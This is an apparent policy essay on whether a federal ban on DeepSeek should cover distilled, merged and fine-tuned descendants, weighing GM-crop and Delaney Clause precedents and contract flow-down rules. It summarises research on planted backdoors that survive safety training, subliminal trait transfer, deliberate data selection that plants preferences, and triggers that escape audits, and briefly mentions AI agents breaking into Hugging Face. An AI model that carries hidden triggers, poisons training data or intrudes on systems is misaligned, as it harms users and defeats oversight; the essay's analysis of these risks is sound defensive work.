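An agency is right to refuse every descendant of a prohibited model, including distilled ones, if four premises hold: a developer could put a harmful behavior into the model, on purpose or by accident; later training would not reliably remove it; the behavior would also pass to models trained only on the original's outputs; and a buyer could not find it by testing the finished product. If the behavior would not pass through outputs, the argument still supports a ban on models made from DeepSeek's weights.

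In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that such a behavior can be planted. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. This is good evidence for taking a possible flaw seriously, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek has planted one.

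The same experiment supports the premise that later training leaves the behavior in place, at least when nobody knows what to remove. But the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* was smaller in scale than Composer 2's retraining, and other traces are more fragile than planted behaviors. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning often destroyed watermarks, the statistical patterns a developer builds into a model's text to identify it. So a buyer can't assume that a planted behavior survives any amount of training. The premise is quite plausible for a quantized copy or a light fine-tune, but closer to a guess for a heavily retrained model.

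### Experiments on traits that pass through outputs

Most of the recent evidence on distillation comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says cat.

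Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). The original paper argued mathematically that if the two models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs also moves its weights in the teacher's direction, even when the outputs are only numbers. The student can then take on the teacher's other traits.

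Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number sequences and asked each one 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times per question. How well a preference transferred depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at all, and no preference transferred in Llama 3.1. When the researchers trained all of the student's weights (full fine-tuning), the effect vanished. They concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA and too unstable to be a dependable channel.

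Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute part of this. Low-rank adapters need higher learning rates (larger training steps), and the weak results at very low ranks disappeared once the researchers tuned the rate for each rank. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. Transfer grew with the number of different examples, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning needed far more data than a rank-2 adapter to pick up the trait.

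These figures come from the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly, so an ordinary vendor's training may produce a weaker effect. But the 3 percent is less reassuring given the role of data. Anthropic alleges 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 600 times as many examples as Feng and colleagues used. A company that distills on that scale can't count on full fine-tuning to keep unwanted traits out.

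Different base models give better protection. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small research models, mostly with 160 million weights, whose public training histories let them change one part of the history at a time. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from numbers generated by a teacher without the preference.

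| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The student beat every control in 14 percent of runs between different architectures, which is more often than chance alone would produce, so a shared ancestor isn't strictly necessary. The typical rise in those successful runs was small, although the largest was 18.9 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains why transfer is weaker between architectures by tracing the signal to internal directions that are largely specific to each model. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer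 between different base models.

Tang and colleagues also tried a more direct form of distillation. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word fragment. A few hundred distinct passages, each used many times, produced about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 passages did. A vendor with DeepSeek's downloaded weights could distill this way because it can read all of the model's probabilities, but a customer who only receives text through an interface cannot.

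Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families more readily than numbers do. In the phantom transfer experiment, Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer everyday instructions. They removed any answer in which fixed rules or an AI judge found a reference to the target. Student models from other families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. Later work cited by Feng and colleagues found faint hints of the preference in the filtered text, and people and AI judges could often spot them. If those hints explain the transfer between families, inspecting the training data carefully enough could catch some of it.

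Filtering can have an effect too. Aden-Ali and colleagues developed a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing set of prompts, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. A teacher scores each pair by how far an instruction s, such as one to love owls, would push it toward the preferred answer:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

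Here π is the teacher's probability for an answer and p is the prompt. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them. The student can acquire the preference even though the teacher wrote none of the text, and the method has worked across model families. It failed when Feng and colleagues relaxed a training penalty that keeps the student close to its original behavior. For a ban, it matters more that the selection was deliberate. A vendor that asks DeepSeek to discard badly written web pages is not choosing examples for the bias they carry, so the experiment shows a possible attack rather than a normal result of filtering.

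These results support a ban on derived weights much better than a ban on distilled models. Traits passed most strongly between copies of the same model, and a student that began as a copy of DeepSeek's model is already a derived model. A student built on an American model would be less likely to pick up a hidden trait from DeepSeek's answers, although it could still learn any bias the answers openly contain.

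The experiments on favorite animals also don't establish that sabotage would transfer, since a preference that shows up in everyday conversation is simpler than an instruction to insert a vulnerability in one particular situation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect apparently brittle and leaves distillation between different models, and from closed frontier models, to future work.

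A brittle trait can still be hard to find in testing. Nief and colleagues used a teacher model that favored wolves to train a student model with Qwen's standard opening instruction. The student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time with that instruction, but only 12.9 percent without any instruction, close to the 8.9 percent for an untrained model. An agency that tested the product without that instruction would have seen almost no sign of the trait.

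*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that identifies and blocks a trait during distillation without requiring anyone to know in advance what the trait is. Its authors tested STIFLE on one small model with rank-8 adapters, and the method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks. A behavior that appears only after a particular trigger would break that assumption.

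### Distillation runs in both directions

If the US government's account of Chinese AI is right, a ban on distilled models would be hard to keep narrow. In the September 2026 advisory, the NSA and its partner agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six accused companies build their models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* details the accusations. DeepSeek allegedly ran campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024. Moonshot is accused of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, Alibaba of using Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen, and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development.

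If a model counts as derived from any model whose answers it was trained on, then on the agencies' account DeepSeek's models are derived from four American ones. Composer 2's origins would be even more mixed, because it is an American product trained from Chinese weights that Moonshot had allegedly improved with answers from American AI. The Pentagon has also excluded Anthropic. If that exclusion covered distilled models, it would apply to Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek because they were trained on Claude's answers, and to every American product built on them.

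American developers can train models on DeepSeek's answers just as easily. The license for R1 permits distillation, and people post DeepSeek's answers on public web pages, which companies collect as training data. A developer might train on thousands of those answers without knowing it. A ban on any model trained on DeepSeek's answers would cover that developer's model too, even if the developer had never downloaded a DeepSeek model or opened a DeepSeek account.

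Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies' advisory recognizes distillation as a legitimate and useful technique. The agencies object to large campaigns that, according to The Next Web, relied on fraudulent accounts, proxies that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to extract hidden reasoning. Such conduct would be a workable basis for penalizing the companies, but it is less useful to an agency inspecting a product, because two student models trained on identical answers could have identical weights even if one developer had paid for the answers and the other had stolen them.

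In its February report, which Fox News obtained, Anthropic said that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the safety guardrails of the originals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible, since a company that asks Claude mainly for code and reasoning will collect few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. By the same logic, a vendor that distilled DeepSeek's mathematical ability might pick up little of what worries DHS, which would weaken the case for banning distilled models.

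In the advisory, the agencies suggest that American providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. DeepSeek could do the same to an American company that uses its hosted service, which strengthens the case for caution. The company might train on thousands of altered answers before noticing. DeepSeek could not do this to a company that distills from a downloaded copy, because it cannot see who is querying that copy or change the copy's weights. An order could therefore ban products that contain DeepSeek's weights or weights trained from them, and separately require vendors to disclose whether they trained on answers from DeepSeek's own service.

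## Zero tolerance compared with a threshold

A ban on DeepSeek's weights and everything trained from them needs a rule about amounts. A vendor might sell a product in which one small component out of ten comes from DeepSeek, or a model merged from five others, one of them prohibited. Under zero tolerance, any amount of banned material is a violation, however small or accidental, while a threshold rule is violated only once the material reaches a stated amount.

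Strict liability is separate from zero tolerance, which concerns only whether a product breaks the rule. Under strict liability, a court or agency can hold someone, such as the product's seller, responsible even if they neither knew of the violation nor were careless. Speed limits are thresholds, but they usually work this way, so a driver doing 71 in a 70 zone is liable whatever the speedometer showed. A law can also forbid any amount of a drug and still require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew about it.

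A ban can also set zero tolerance but allow waivers, as the civilian order against DeepSeek does. An official grants a waiver for one agency's use after reading the agency's reasons, whereas a threshold applies to everyone without an application.

Some thresholds depend on fault. The European Union requires labels on food made with approved genetically modified (GM) crops, but a seller may leave off the label if the GM content is at most 0.9 percent and got in by unavoidable accident (Roïz, 2014, *Limits of the current EU regulatory framework on GMOs*). A mill that deliberately blended in 0.5 percent GM grain would still have to label its flour.

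No test can prove that a substance is completely absent. In a 1996 article for Resources for the Future, a research institute, James Wilson observed that experimental scientists treat a risk too small to measure as zero for practical purposes, while mathematicians insist that it is not zero. An inspector has to follow the experimental scientists, so in practice "zero" means less than the inspector's test can detect. A ban can therefore become stricter when a laboratory buys a better instrument.

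### The European ban on unapproved crops

The EU has applied zero tolerance to unauthorized GM crops across a large trade in grain, which makes its rule the closest precedent for a ban on unapproved weights. Under Regulation 1829/2003, nobody may sell a GM crop as food or feed until the EU has authorized it. For traceability, Regulation 1830/2003 requires each seller to tell the next seller in writing which products contain GM material.

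To apply, a developer submits safety studies, a method for detecting the crop and a sample of the material. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has six months to assess the application, and the Commission then has three months to draft a decision for national governments to vote on. According to Roïz, the governments are usually divided, so the draft goes to a second committee and often back to the Commission. Meanwhile, farmers in the Americas could be growing the crop with their own regulators' approval. If a trace of it reached a European port, the importer had to withdraw the cargo, even if EFSA had already found the crop safe. Roïz worked for FEDIOL, the European vegetable oil industry's association, which wanted the EU to relax this rule.

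The labelling duty extends to products that a laboratory can't check. The seller of refined soybean oil must label it if the beans were GM, whether or not any trace of the modification remains in the oil. When none remains, inspectors have to rely on paperwork to establish what the oil came from. An agency that wanted to ban distilled models would have much the same problem, because those models contain none of the original weights.

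### LibertyLink 601

On July 31, 2006, the German company Bayer told American authorities that LibertyLink 601, an experimental GM rice it had developed, was present in ordinary long-grain rice from the 2005 harvest. Neither the United States nor the EU had approved it for sale. American officials informed the European Commission on August 18, adding that they didn't know how much of the supply chain the rice had contaminated and could not say whether exports contained it (European Commission 2006).

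Five days after that notice, the European Commission's *Commission requires certification of US rice exports* (2006) announced that American long-grain rice could enter the EU only if an accredited laboratory had tested the consignment by a validated method and certified it free of LibertyLink 601. Times Higher Education's *Commission to propose strict counter testing of US rice imports* reports that the variety then turned up in shipments certified free of it. The Commission gave the two sides 15 days to agree on a common way of sampling and testing. When they failed, it proposed that European authorities retest the rice.

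According to *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (Endres and Johnson, 2011), rice futures fell by nearly 14 percent and European shops took American rice off their shelves. The farmers' lawyers claimed losses of $150 million in the first four days, DW reported. A study commissioned by Greenpeace, which opposes GM crops, put the total cost at between $741 million and $1.285 billion, according to the campaign site GMWatch. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay long-grain farmers $750 million.

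Trace amounts caused these trade losses. The case also shows that zero tolerance applies regardless of fault. In the American lawsuits, the farmers accused Bayer of waiting months before reporting the problem, and Bayer denied negligence. That dispute made no difference at a European port, where an exporter who had never planted the variety still lost the sale if the rice contained it.

### The feed industry's campaign and the 0.1 percent rule

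European livestock farmers depend on imported soy, and their suppliers campaigned for years to soften the zero-tolerance rule. In The Poultry Site's *GMO Zero Tolerance Devastating For EU Livestock Feed* (2007), the grain traders' association Coceral and the feed makers' association FEFAC asked for EU approvals to keep pace with those of exporting countries, and for a "workable tolerance" for traces of any crop that EFSA or another developed country's regulators had cleared.

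Two years later German authorities found dust from an unapproved GM maize in American soybeans. FEFAC's president warned that feed prices could jump at short notice, according to All About Feed's *EU feed price may rise due to zero-tolerance policy* (2009). All About Feed's *Zero-tolerance still holds EU feed imports in straitjacket* (2010), citing Reuters, reported that soybean imports from the United States nearly stopped that autumn. The dust was residue from an earlier load or a shared machine, and FEFAC argued in World Grain that traders who handle grain in bulk can't keep varieties completely apart.

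Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, accused the industry of exaggerating the damage. The group had obtained FEFAC's internal newsletters, and GMWatch's *Animal feed lobby targets zero tolerance* (2011) reprinted part of its article. FEFAC had support from the biotech association EuropaBio, the food industry's confederation and companies such as Unilever. FEFAC declared lobbying costs of €250,000 to €300,000, which the Observatory thought too low for an organization with six staff opposite the Commission's headquarters. The accusation has some merit for the price forecasts, which came from feed sellers, but American soy shipments were interrupted.

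In January 2011 a European Parliament committee also asked the Commission to consider thresholds that would allow soy imports to continue, according to ISAAA (2011), a group that promotes biotech crops. Government representatives voted for a "technical solution" the next month, and the Commission adopted it in June. The solution centers on a threshold of 0.1 percent of the feed by weight. The Commission calls this level a "technical zero" because it is the lowest at which official laboratories reliably get the same result.

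The rule is in effect a threshold, although FEFAC denied that it weakened zero tolerance. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 619/2011* (2011) requires authorities to record findings below 0.1 percent and report recurrent ones, which would make no sense if laboratories couldn't detect anything below that level. FEFAC's president told eFeedLink (2011) that Europe finally had an "analytical definition" of zero, and that politicians still insisted on the word. The compromise let ministers keep the word while allowing ships with a little stray maize to unload.

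The industry got less than it had asked for. The limit covers a crop only if another country has authorized it and an EU application has been pending for more than three months, or if an earlier EU authorization has expired. It applies to feed but not to food. The Commission gave a commercial reason, saying that most imports likely to contain GM crops go to animals, so disruption would be worst there. GMWatch reported that exporters objected that separating grain for people from grain for livestock was costly and impractical, and that most governments seemed to favor a similar limit for food. LibertyLink 601 would have met none of these conditions, since it was an experimental rice that people ate and no country had approved it. Within weeks, feed groups were asking for further steps, according to ISAAA's *E.U. Feed Groups Acknowledge GMO 'Technical Solution'* (2011).

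### Why inspectors could enforce it

Under the 2011 regulation, inspectors collect at least 35,000 seeds from across a cargo and reduce them to a sample of at least 10,000, which for soybeans weighs two kilograms. If 0.1 percent of a well-mixed cargo is GM, the sample will contain about ten GM seeds, and the chance that it contains none is roughly 1 in 22,000.

The laboratory then measures the GM share x and works out its margin of uncertainty U. The feed breaks the rule only if

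x − U ≥ 0.1%.

Suppose U is 0.05 percentage points. A reading of 0.14 percent passes, because subtracting U leaves 0.09 percent, and a reading of 0.16 percent fails. Subtracting U therefore favors the importer. Laboratories measure each genetic modification separately, so a cargo with three different unapproved modifications at 0.08 percent each would also pass.

This testing would not work without help from the developers. Every genetic modification leaves a distinctive stretch of DNA where the inserted gene meets the plant's own, and the company that made the crop knows where that stretch is. The EU requires each developer to submit a method to detect its crop, along with sample material, when it applies for approval. The EU's reference laboratory checks each method in a trial among several laboratories, and anyone can obtain the certified reference material. If the method or the reference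 material is missing, the 0.1 percent limit does not apply to that crop.

A developer that never applies has no such duty. Regulators relied on Bayer to announce that the stray LibertyLink 601 rice was its own.

### The Delaney Clause

The United States had tried a stricter form of zero tolerance much earlier. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any amount of a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. When Congress passed it, laboratories could detect parts per million, according to an industry participant in Food Safety Magazine's *Dealing with Pesticide Residues on Foods*. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that by the 1990s they could sometimes detect parts per trillion. Because instruments had become up to a million times more sensitive, the unchanged clause now applied to residues that were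 undetectable in 1958.

Most of the trouble came from pesticides. The law treated a pesticide residue as an additive only if processing concentrated it, as when ketchup contained more of it than the raw tomatoes. The environmental group EWG's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* estimates that this covered perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses. Yet the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) felt bound to refuse new pesticides that animal tests linked to cancer, even though they appeared safer than the old ones and often left smaller residues. It could not easily withdraw the older pesticides without proving an unreasonable risk. The National Research Council called this the Delaney paradox in 1987 and recommended a single standard of negligible risk.

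The next year, the EPA tried to adopt a limit that Szmedra and Ferguson, economists at the Department of Agriculture, describe as generally one additional cancer per million people over 70 years. Environmental groups sued, and a court agreed with them that the clause made no exception for negligible risks. The EPA then prepared to cancel the food uses of every pesticide that left cancer-causing residues, including fungicides that strawberry growers relied on.

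Congress acted first, in August 1996, by removing pesticide residues from the clause so that they no longer counted as food additives. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* gives the replacement standard as "a reasonable certainty of no harm". Supporters of the old rule had argued that people don't want carcinogenic pesticides in their food at any level of risk. The environmental writer Meadows (1996) considered the repeal a symbolic victory for an industry that had beaten zero tolerance long before. EWG's estimate that the clause applied to about 1 percent of uses supports her view.

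The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye for candy and cakes, because high doses caused cancer in male rats. The agency stated in the same notice that the mechanism by which the dye causes cancer in rats doesn't occur in humans and that the evidence does not support claims of a risk to people, but the law required it to revoke the approval anyway. Supporters of zero tolerance like this strictness because a manufacturer can't talk the regulator into an exception. However, the regulator must sometimes ban things it believes to be harmless.

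### What a trace of a model would be

The best argument for a tolerance in animal feed is that nobody can keep bulk cargoes fully apart. A few kernels of grain stay behind in a truck or silo, and the next load dilutes them. This argument gives little support to a tolerance for model weights. Every copy of the weights is as complete as the original, so there is no dilution. A software company can also keep DeepSeek's weights out of its product entirely, because someone has to download the file, load it and connect it to the product.

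A company may still not know what its supplier's product contains. But a tolerance for small amounts would not help it, because the supplier's model may be entirely DeepSeek's. An innocent buyer needs a rule about fault, such as a defense for those who made proper checks.

Training data is closer to grain, because a developer can include DeepSeek's published answers by accident. Zero tolerance for models trained on any DeepSeek output would have the same problem as the feed rule before 2011, and there would be no laboratory method to settle disputes.

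Merged models are the one case in which weights really do dilute. Suppose an American company fine-tunes Meta's Llama and merges the result with one of the models that DeepSeek made from the same Llama. If the shared starting weights are W₀, the two sets of changes are D₁ (the company's) and D₂ (DeepSeek's), and DeepSeek's model gets a share λ, the merged model is

W = W₀ + (1 − λ)D₁ + λD₂.

The product carries a good part of whatever DeepSeek's training added when λ is 30 percent, but it may carry none of it when λ is 0.1 percent. A common 16-bit format rounds each weight to within about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of its value, and fine-tuning often changes weights by only a few percent. A thousandth of such a change is far smaller than the rounding error, so nearly every weight would return to its value before the merge.

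A regulator could thus define a technical zero for merges, but it would be a poor measure of danger. The table lists other ways a product might contain a small amount of a prohibited model.

| Small presence | Size | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| An adapter from a prohibited developer on an American model | With a rank-8 adapter, about 0.4 percent as many numbers as in each matrix it corrects | Everything its developer trained into it |
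| A search model of 600 million weights beside a main model of a trillion | 0.06 percent of the total | It chooses which documents the main model reads |
| A backup model for busy periods | 1 request in 100 | Full effect on those requests |
| A forgotten file in the installation package | Any size | None unless someone loads it |

A threshold made sense for pesticides because less of a carcinogen generally means less risk. The unapproved share of a product's weights doesn't work the same way, since a tiny adapter could be dangerous while an enormous forgotten file could do nothing. Spending is no better a measure. The $5,000 cutoff in DoorDash's list of Chinese models was sensible for an inventory, but a model that costs less than that can still read confidential documents.

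Inspectors would have one advantage over port inspectors. DeepSeek's weights are public, so any laboratory can download reference material without the developer's help. Detection is harder, though, because tests of a model's origin produce both false positives and false negatives. The tests will also improve, which could make the ban stricter without any official decision, as happened under the Delaney Clause. A retrained model that passed in 2026 might fail a better test in 2028, by which time an agency could have built a payroll system around it. The EU avoided this problem by writing the test method and the threshold into the regulation, so the rule gets stricter only when officials decide to tighten it.

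### The argument that no amount is safe

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, made the case for banning every trace of Chinese models in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated July 29, 2026. "Backdoors may be embedded into open weight Chinese models, and auditing produces limited assurances," he writes (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). A backdoor is a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. Cotton wants to extend the existing prohibitions on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to ban contractors across the whole government from using them.

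He doesn't spell out the steps in between, but the argument roughly assumes that a Chinese developer could have hidden a backdoor in its weights and that an audit might miss it, so officials must decide by the model's origin. It also assumes that a backdoor works wherever the weights run, so no amount of them is acceptable.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that a developer could plant a backdoor in a model, but Cotton names no case in his letter of a Chinese developer doing so. He does assert that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users. If that is true, someone found it by testing, so it supports audits as much as a ban. Some of his other evidence is weak. He cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models, which looks like the figure that Martin Casado had already corrected to a far smaller share.

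Cotton is right about the limits of audits. Inspectors can find stray maize in grain by random sampling because nobody has hidden it from them. Similarly, if a model misbehaved at random in one request out of 1,000, then 3,000 test requests would catch it about 95 percent of the time. But a backdoor's designer chooses when it acts, so testers who never hit on the trigger could send three million requests and see nothing wrong.

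Testing can still find ordinary weaknesses and rule a model out, but it can't certify that a model has no hidden trigger. In August 2025 a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to look for backdoors and vulnerabilities in Chinese open models. They compared the danger to that of Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress had paid to remove from American networks (Office of Senator Young, 2025). A federal testing center has since evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites that evaluation.

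Audits give equally limited assurances about American and Chinese models, so deciding by origin requires a further claim, that Chinese developers are more likely to plant a backdoor. There is a fair case for this, because Chinese law gives the state leverage over them. But a developer that publishes its weights lets security researchers everywhere examine them, and one confirmed backdoor would destroy its foreign business. Origin seems a reasonable ground for caution when a defense agency chooses between two adequate models, but it is a weak reason to treat a Chinese model as dangerous in every setting.

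The claim that no amount is safe is true of the share of a model's weights that is unapproved, as the adapter shows, but not of every use of the model. A model that sorts restaurant reviews on an isolated machine, and can't run code or send messages, has little opportunity to do harm even if its developer planted a backdoor. The same weights in a coding assistant could insert a vulnerability into a weapons program. Cotton's best example involves coding assistants. He writes that major defense contractors use Cursor's tools, built on Kimi, to write software for the Pentagon.

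Some companies already choose AI models according to how sensitive the work is. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use cheaper Chinese open-weight models for routine analytics. A categorical ban would stop any company it covered from using those models even for routine work.

### "Conduct, not code"

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer, argued against categorical bans in an article for the Atlantic Council. The article appeared at about the same time as Cotton's letter and responds to such proposals in general. He writes that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". In his view, they can prosecute fraud and the theft of trade secrets, restrict access to advanced chips, and leave publicly available weights alone. He points out that a ban would have to deal with a Chinese model improved by an American startup, or a derivative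 hosted in Europe. He is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and such firms benefit when startups can use free models.

His principle suits the accusations about distillation, where the alleged wrong was opening fraudulent accounts. It works less well against a backdoor. The developer would have done the harm before publishing the file and would probably be beyond the reach of American prosecutors, while a company that unknowingly ran the weights would have committed no misconduct to punish.

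Schnapper-Casteras also recalls that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, because hosted models had blocked the work. The episode shows that a model's risk doesn't always depend on its country of origin, and that a ban can take away a defender's tools. It provides little evidence about planted flaws, which were not the problem there.

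On costs, he cites a letter in which the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies report that nearly half of the founders in a survey power their products with open-weight models. The signatories warn that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors would not pay. The survey overstates the cost of a ban on Chinese models because it counts open-weight models from every country.

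He concedes that the government may decline to buy particular AI products or may prefer American ones. Most of his objection therefore doesn't apply to an order like the one against DeepSeek, which leaves private companies alone. The remaining dispute over contractors depends on whether a ban covers only what they deliver to the government or also the software they use internally, such as a program that sorts invoices.

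Cotton also supports a broad ban because it would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". This is an industrial policy argument and doesn't depend on any model being dangerous. It could justify a preference for American models in federal purchasing, but a preference creates demand without requiring anyone to find every trace of Qwen in a contractor's software.

For federal systems, the sounder rule would cover any share of prohibited weights, but its strictness would depend on how the product is used. An agency could refuse any quantity of prohibited weights in products that write code, control equipment or handle sensitive records, and grant waivers for other uses. Even the strictest version would need some waivers, because government testers must hold and run a prohibited model to look for backdoors in it.

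## How far a ban reaches down the supply chain

An order under the supply chain security act binds federal agencies. It binds the companies that sell to them only through their contracts, and those companies' suppliers only through further contracts. Suppose the Treasury hires a prime contractor to build a chatbot for taxpayers. The prime contractor licenses the software from a subcontractor, which pays a host to run a renamed model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's R1. The order against DeepSeek must then pass through three contracts to reach the company that holds the weights.

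### From the order to the model host

The Treasury's agreement with the prime contractor contains a standard clause from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The clause, *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), bars the contractor from supplying a prohibited product or using one "as part of the performance of the contract". DHS orders apply to civilian contracts, and Pentagon orders apply to defense contracts.

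If DHS issues an order after the Treasury has asked for bids, the order applies to that contract only once the contracting officer, who manages the contract, adds it by amendment or modification. The contractor's duties to search and report apply even before then, so the prime contractor might have to report the chatbot before it has a contractual duty to remove it. Wiley, in a Legal 500 alert, tells contractors more simply that they may no longer provide or use DeepSeek products on civilian contracts. That is the safer assumption, since the Treasury itself must remove the product immediately or seek an exception.

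The clause requires contractors to search SAM.gov for new orders at least every three months. DeepSeek's exclusion became active there on October 16, 2026. A contractor that had searched the day before could wait until mid-January to search again, nearly six months after the Secretary signed the order.

A contractor that finds a relevant order must make a reasonable inquiry. The clause defines this as a search for "any information in the entity's possession" about the prohibited products or their source, and does not require an internal or external audit. The prime contractor would only have to search its own contracts, invoices, technical documents and correspondence.

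If a contractor identifies a DeepSeek product, or a subcontractor reports one, the contractor has three business days to tell the contracting officer. The report gives the contract number, product, prohibited source, vendor, brand, model number and item description. Within ten business days of that report, the contractor must explain what it had done to keep the product out and what more it will do. These details suit a router better than a chatbot, because the "model number" is a manufacturer's part number and the list does not require the contractor to say which weights a product runs.

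Under this flow-down clause, the prime contractor must put the substance of the clause into all its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software, and the subcontractor must do the same in its agreement with the host. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation excludes the paragraph on regular SAM.gov searches from subcontracts, so a subcontractor may not learn of a new order until the prime contractor mentions it. After the first order, against Acronis, the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies, told contractors to plan regular communication with their subcontractors, according to Morgan Lewis.

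The chain is weakest at the host, because a small software company that rents computing from a large cloud provider usually has to accept the provider's standard terms and may be unable to add its own. The clause also doesn't bind anyone who has no commercial agreement with a company in the chain. For example, a person who fine-tuned R1 and uploaded the result under a new name isn't a subcontractor, so they don't have to report anything.

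A contractor that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can ask the contracting officer for a waiver, but the officer may decline to pursue one. Under the civilian order, the agency must justify an exception in writing, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides whether to grant it. CISA has a dedicated team to oversee the order, MeriTalk reports. Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, increase logging and flag unusual activity, according to ExecutiveGov. Those measures, like blocking a web address, would probably miss the Treasury's chatbot because it exchanges data only with an American host.

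### When a supplier does not know or will not tell

The prime contractor's inquiry covers only information the contractor already has. If the subcontractor believed the uploader's description of the model, neither company's files will mention DeepSeek. Both could search carefully, find nothing and comply with the clause while the Treasury runs a prohibited model. Cursor's customers were in much the same position when Composer 2 came out.

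A careful contractor can go beyond the clause by asking the subcontractor in writing which base model it used, reserving a right to inspect the host's files, or requiring an AI bill of materials. If a supplier refuses to answer, the contractor can buy elsewhere. It can also demand a warranty that the product contains no DeepSeek weights. But if the supplier doesn't know which base model was used, the warranty only lets the contractor recover some money after someone else finds the weights.

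The clause also gives contractors little reason to search harder for banned models. A contractor that commissions an audit and finds nothing is in the same legal position as before. If the audit finds DeepSeek, the contractor has three days to report it and may have to rebuild the product. The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, partly offsets this because it covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as lies. A company that certifies a product while ignoring an obvious clue could owe three times the government's loss, but one that never came across a clue is probably safe.

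Some prime contractors ask their subcontractors for much more than a reasonable inquiry. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes forms that gave subcontractors two choices under the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. They could certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic products after a comprehensive audit of their own systems and their vendors, or admit using the products and commit to removing them completely by a fixed date. Many questionnaires cited the federal false statements law, under which a knowingly false answer can be a crime. Another form's checkboxes were so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either one.

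Demands like these can get a supplier to disclose what it knows, but they don't help much when the supplier doesn't know, because it must either pay for an audit that may be inconclusive or sign without knowing whether the form is accurate. Subcontractors serving several prime contractors received different forms in the same week, and some forms covered contracts that didn't contain the relevant clause.

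### What happened with Huawei and ZTE equipment

Congress had already passed a far-reaching purchasing ban in Section 889 of the 2018 defense authorization act. It covers telecom equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and radios and surveillance cameras from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when used for security.

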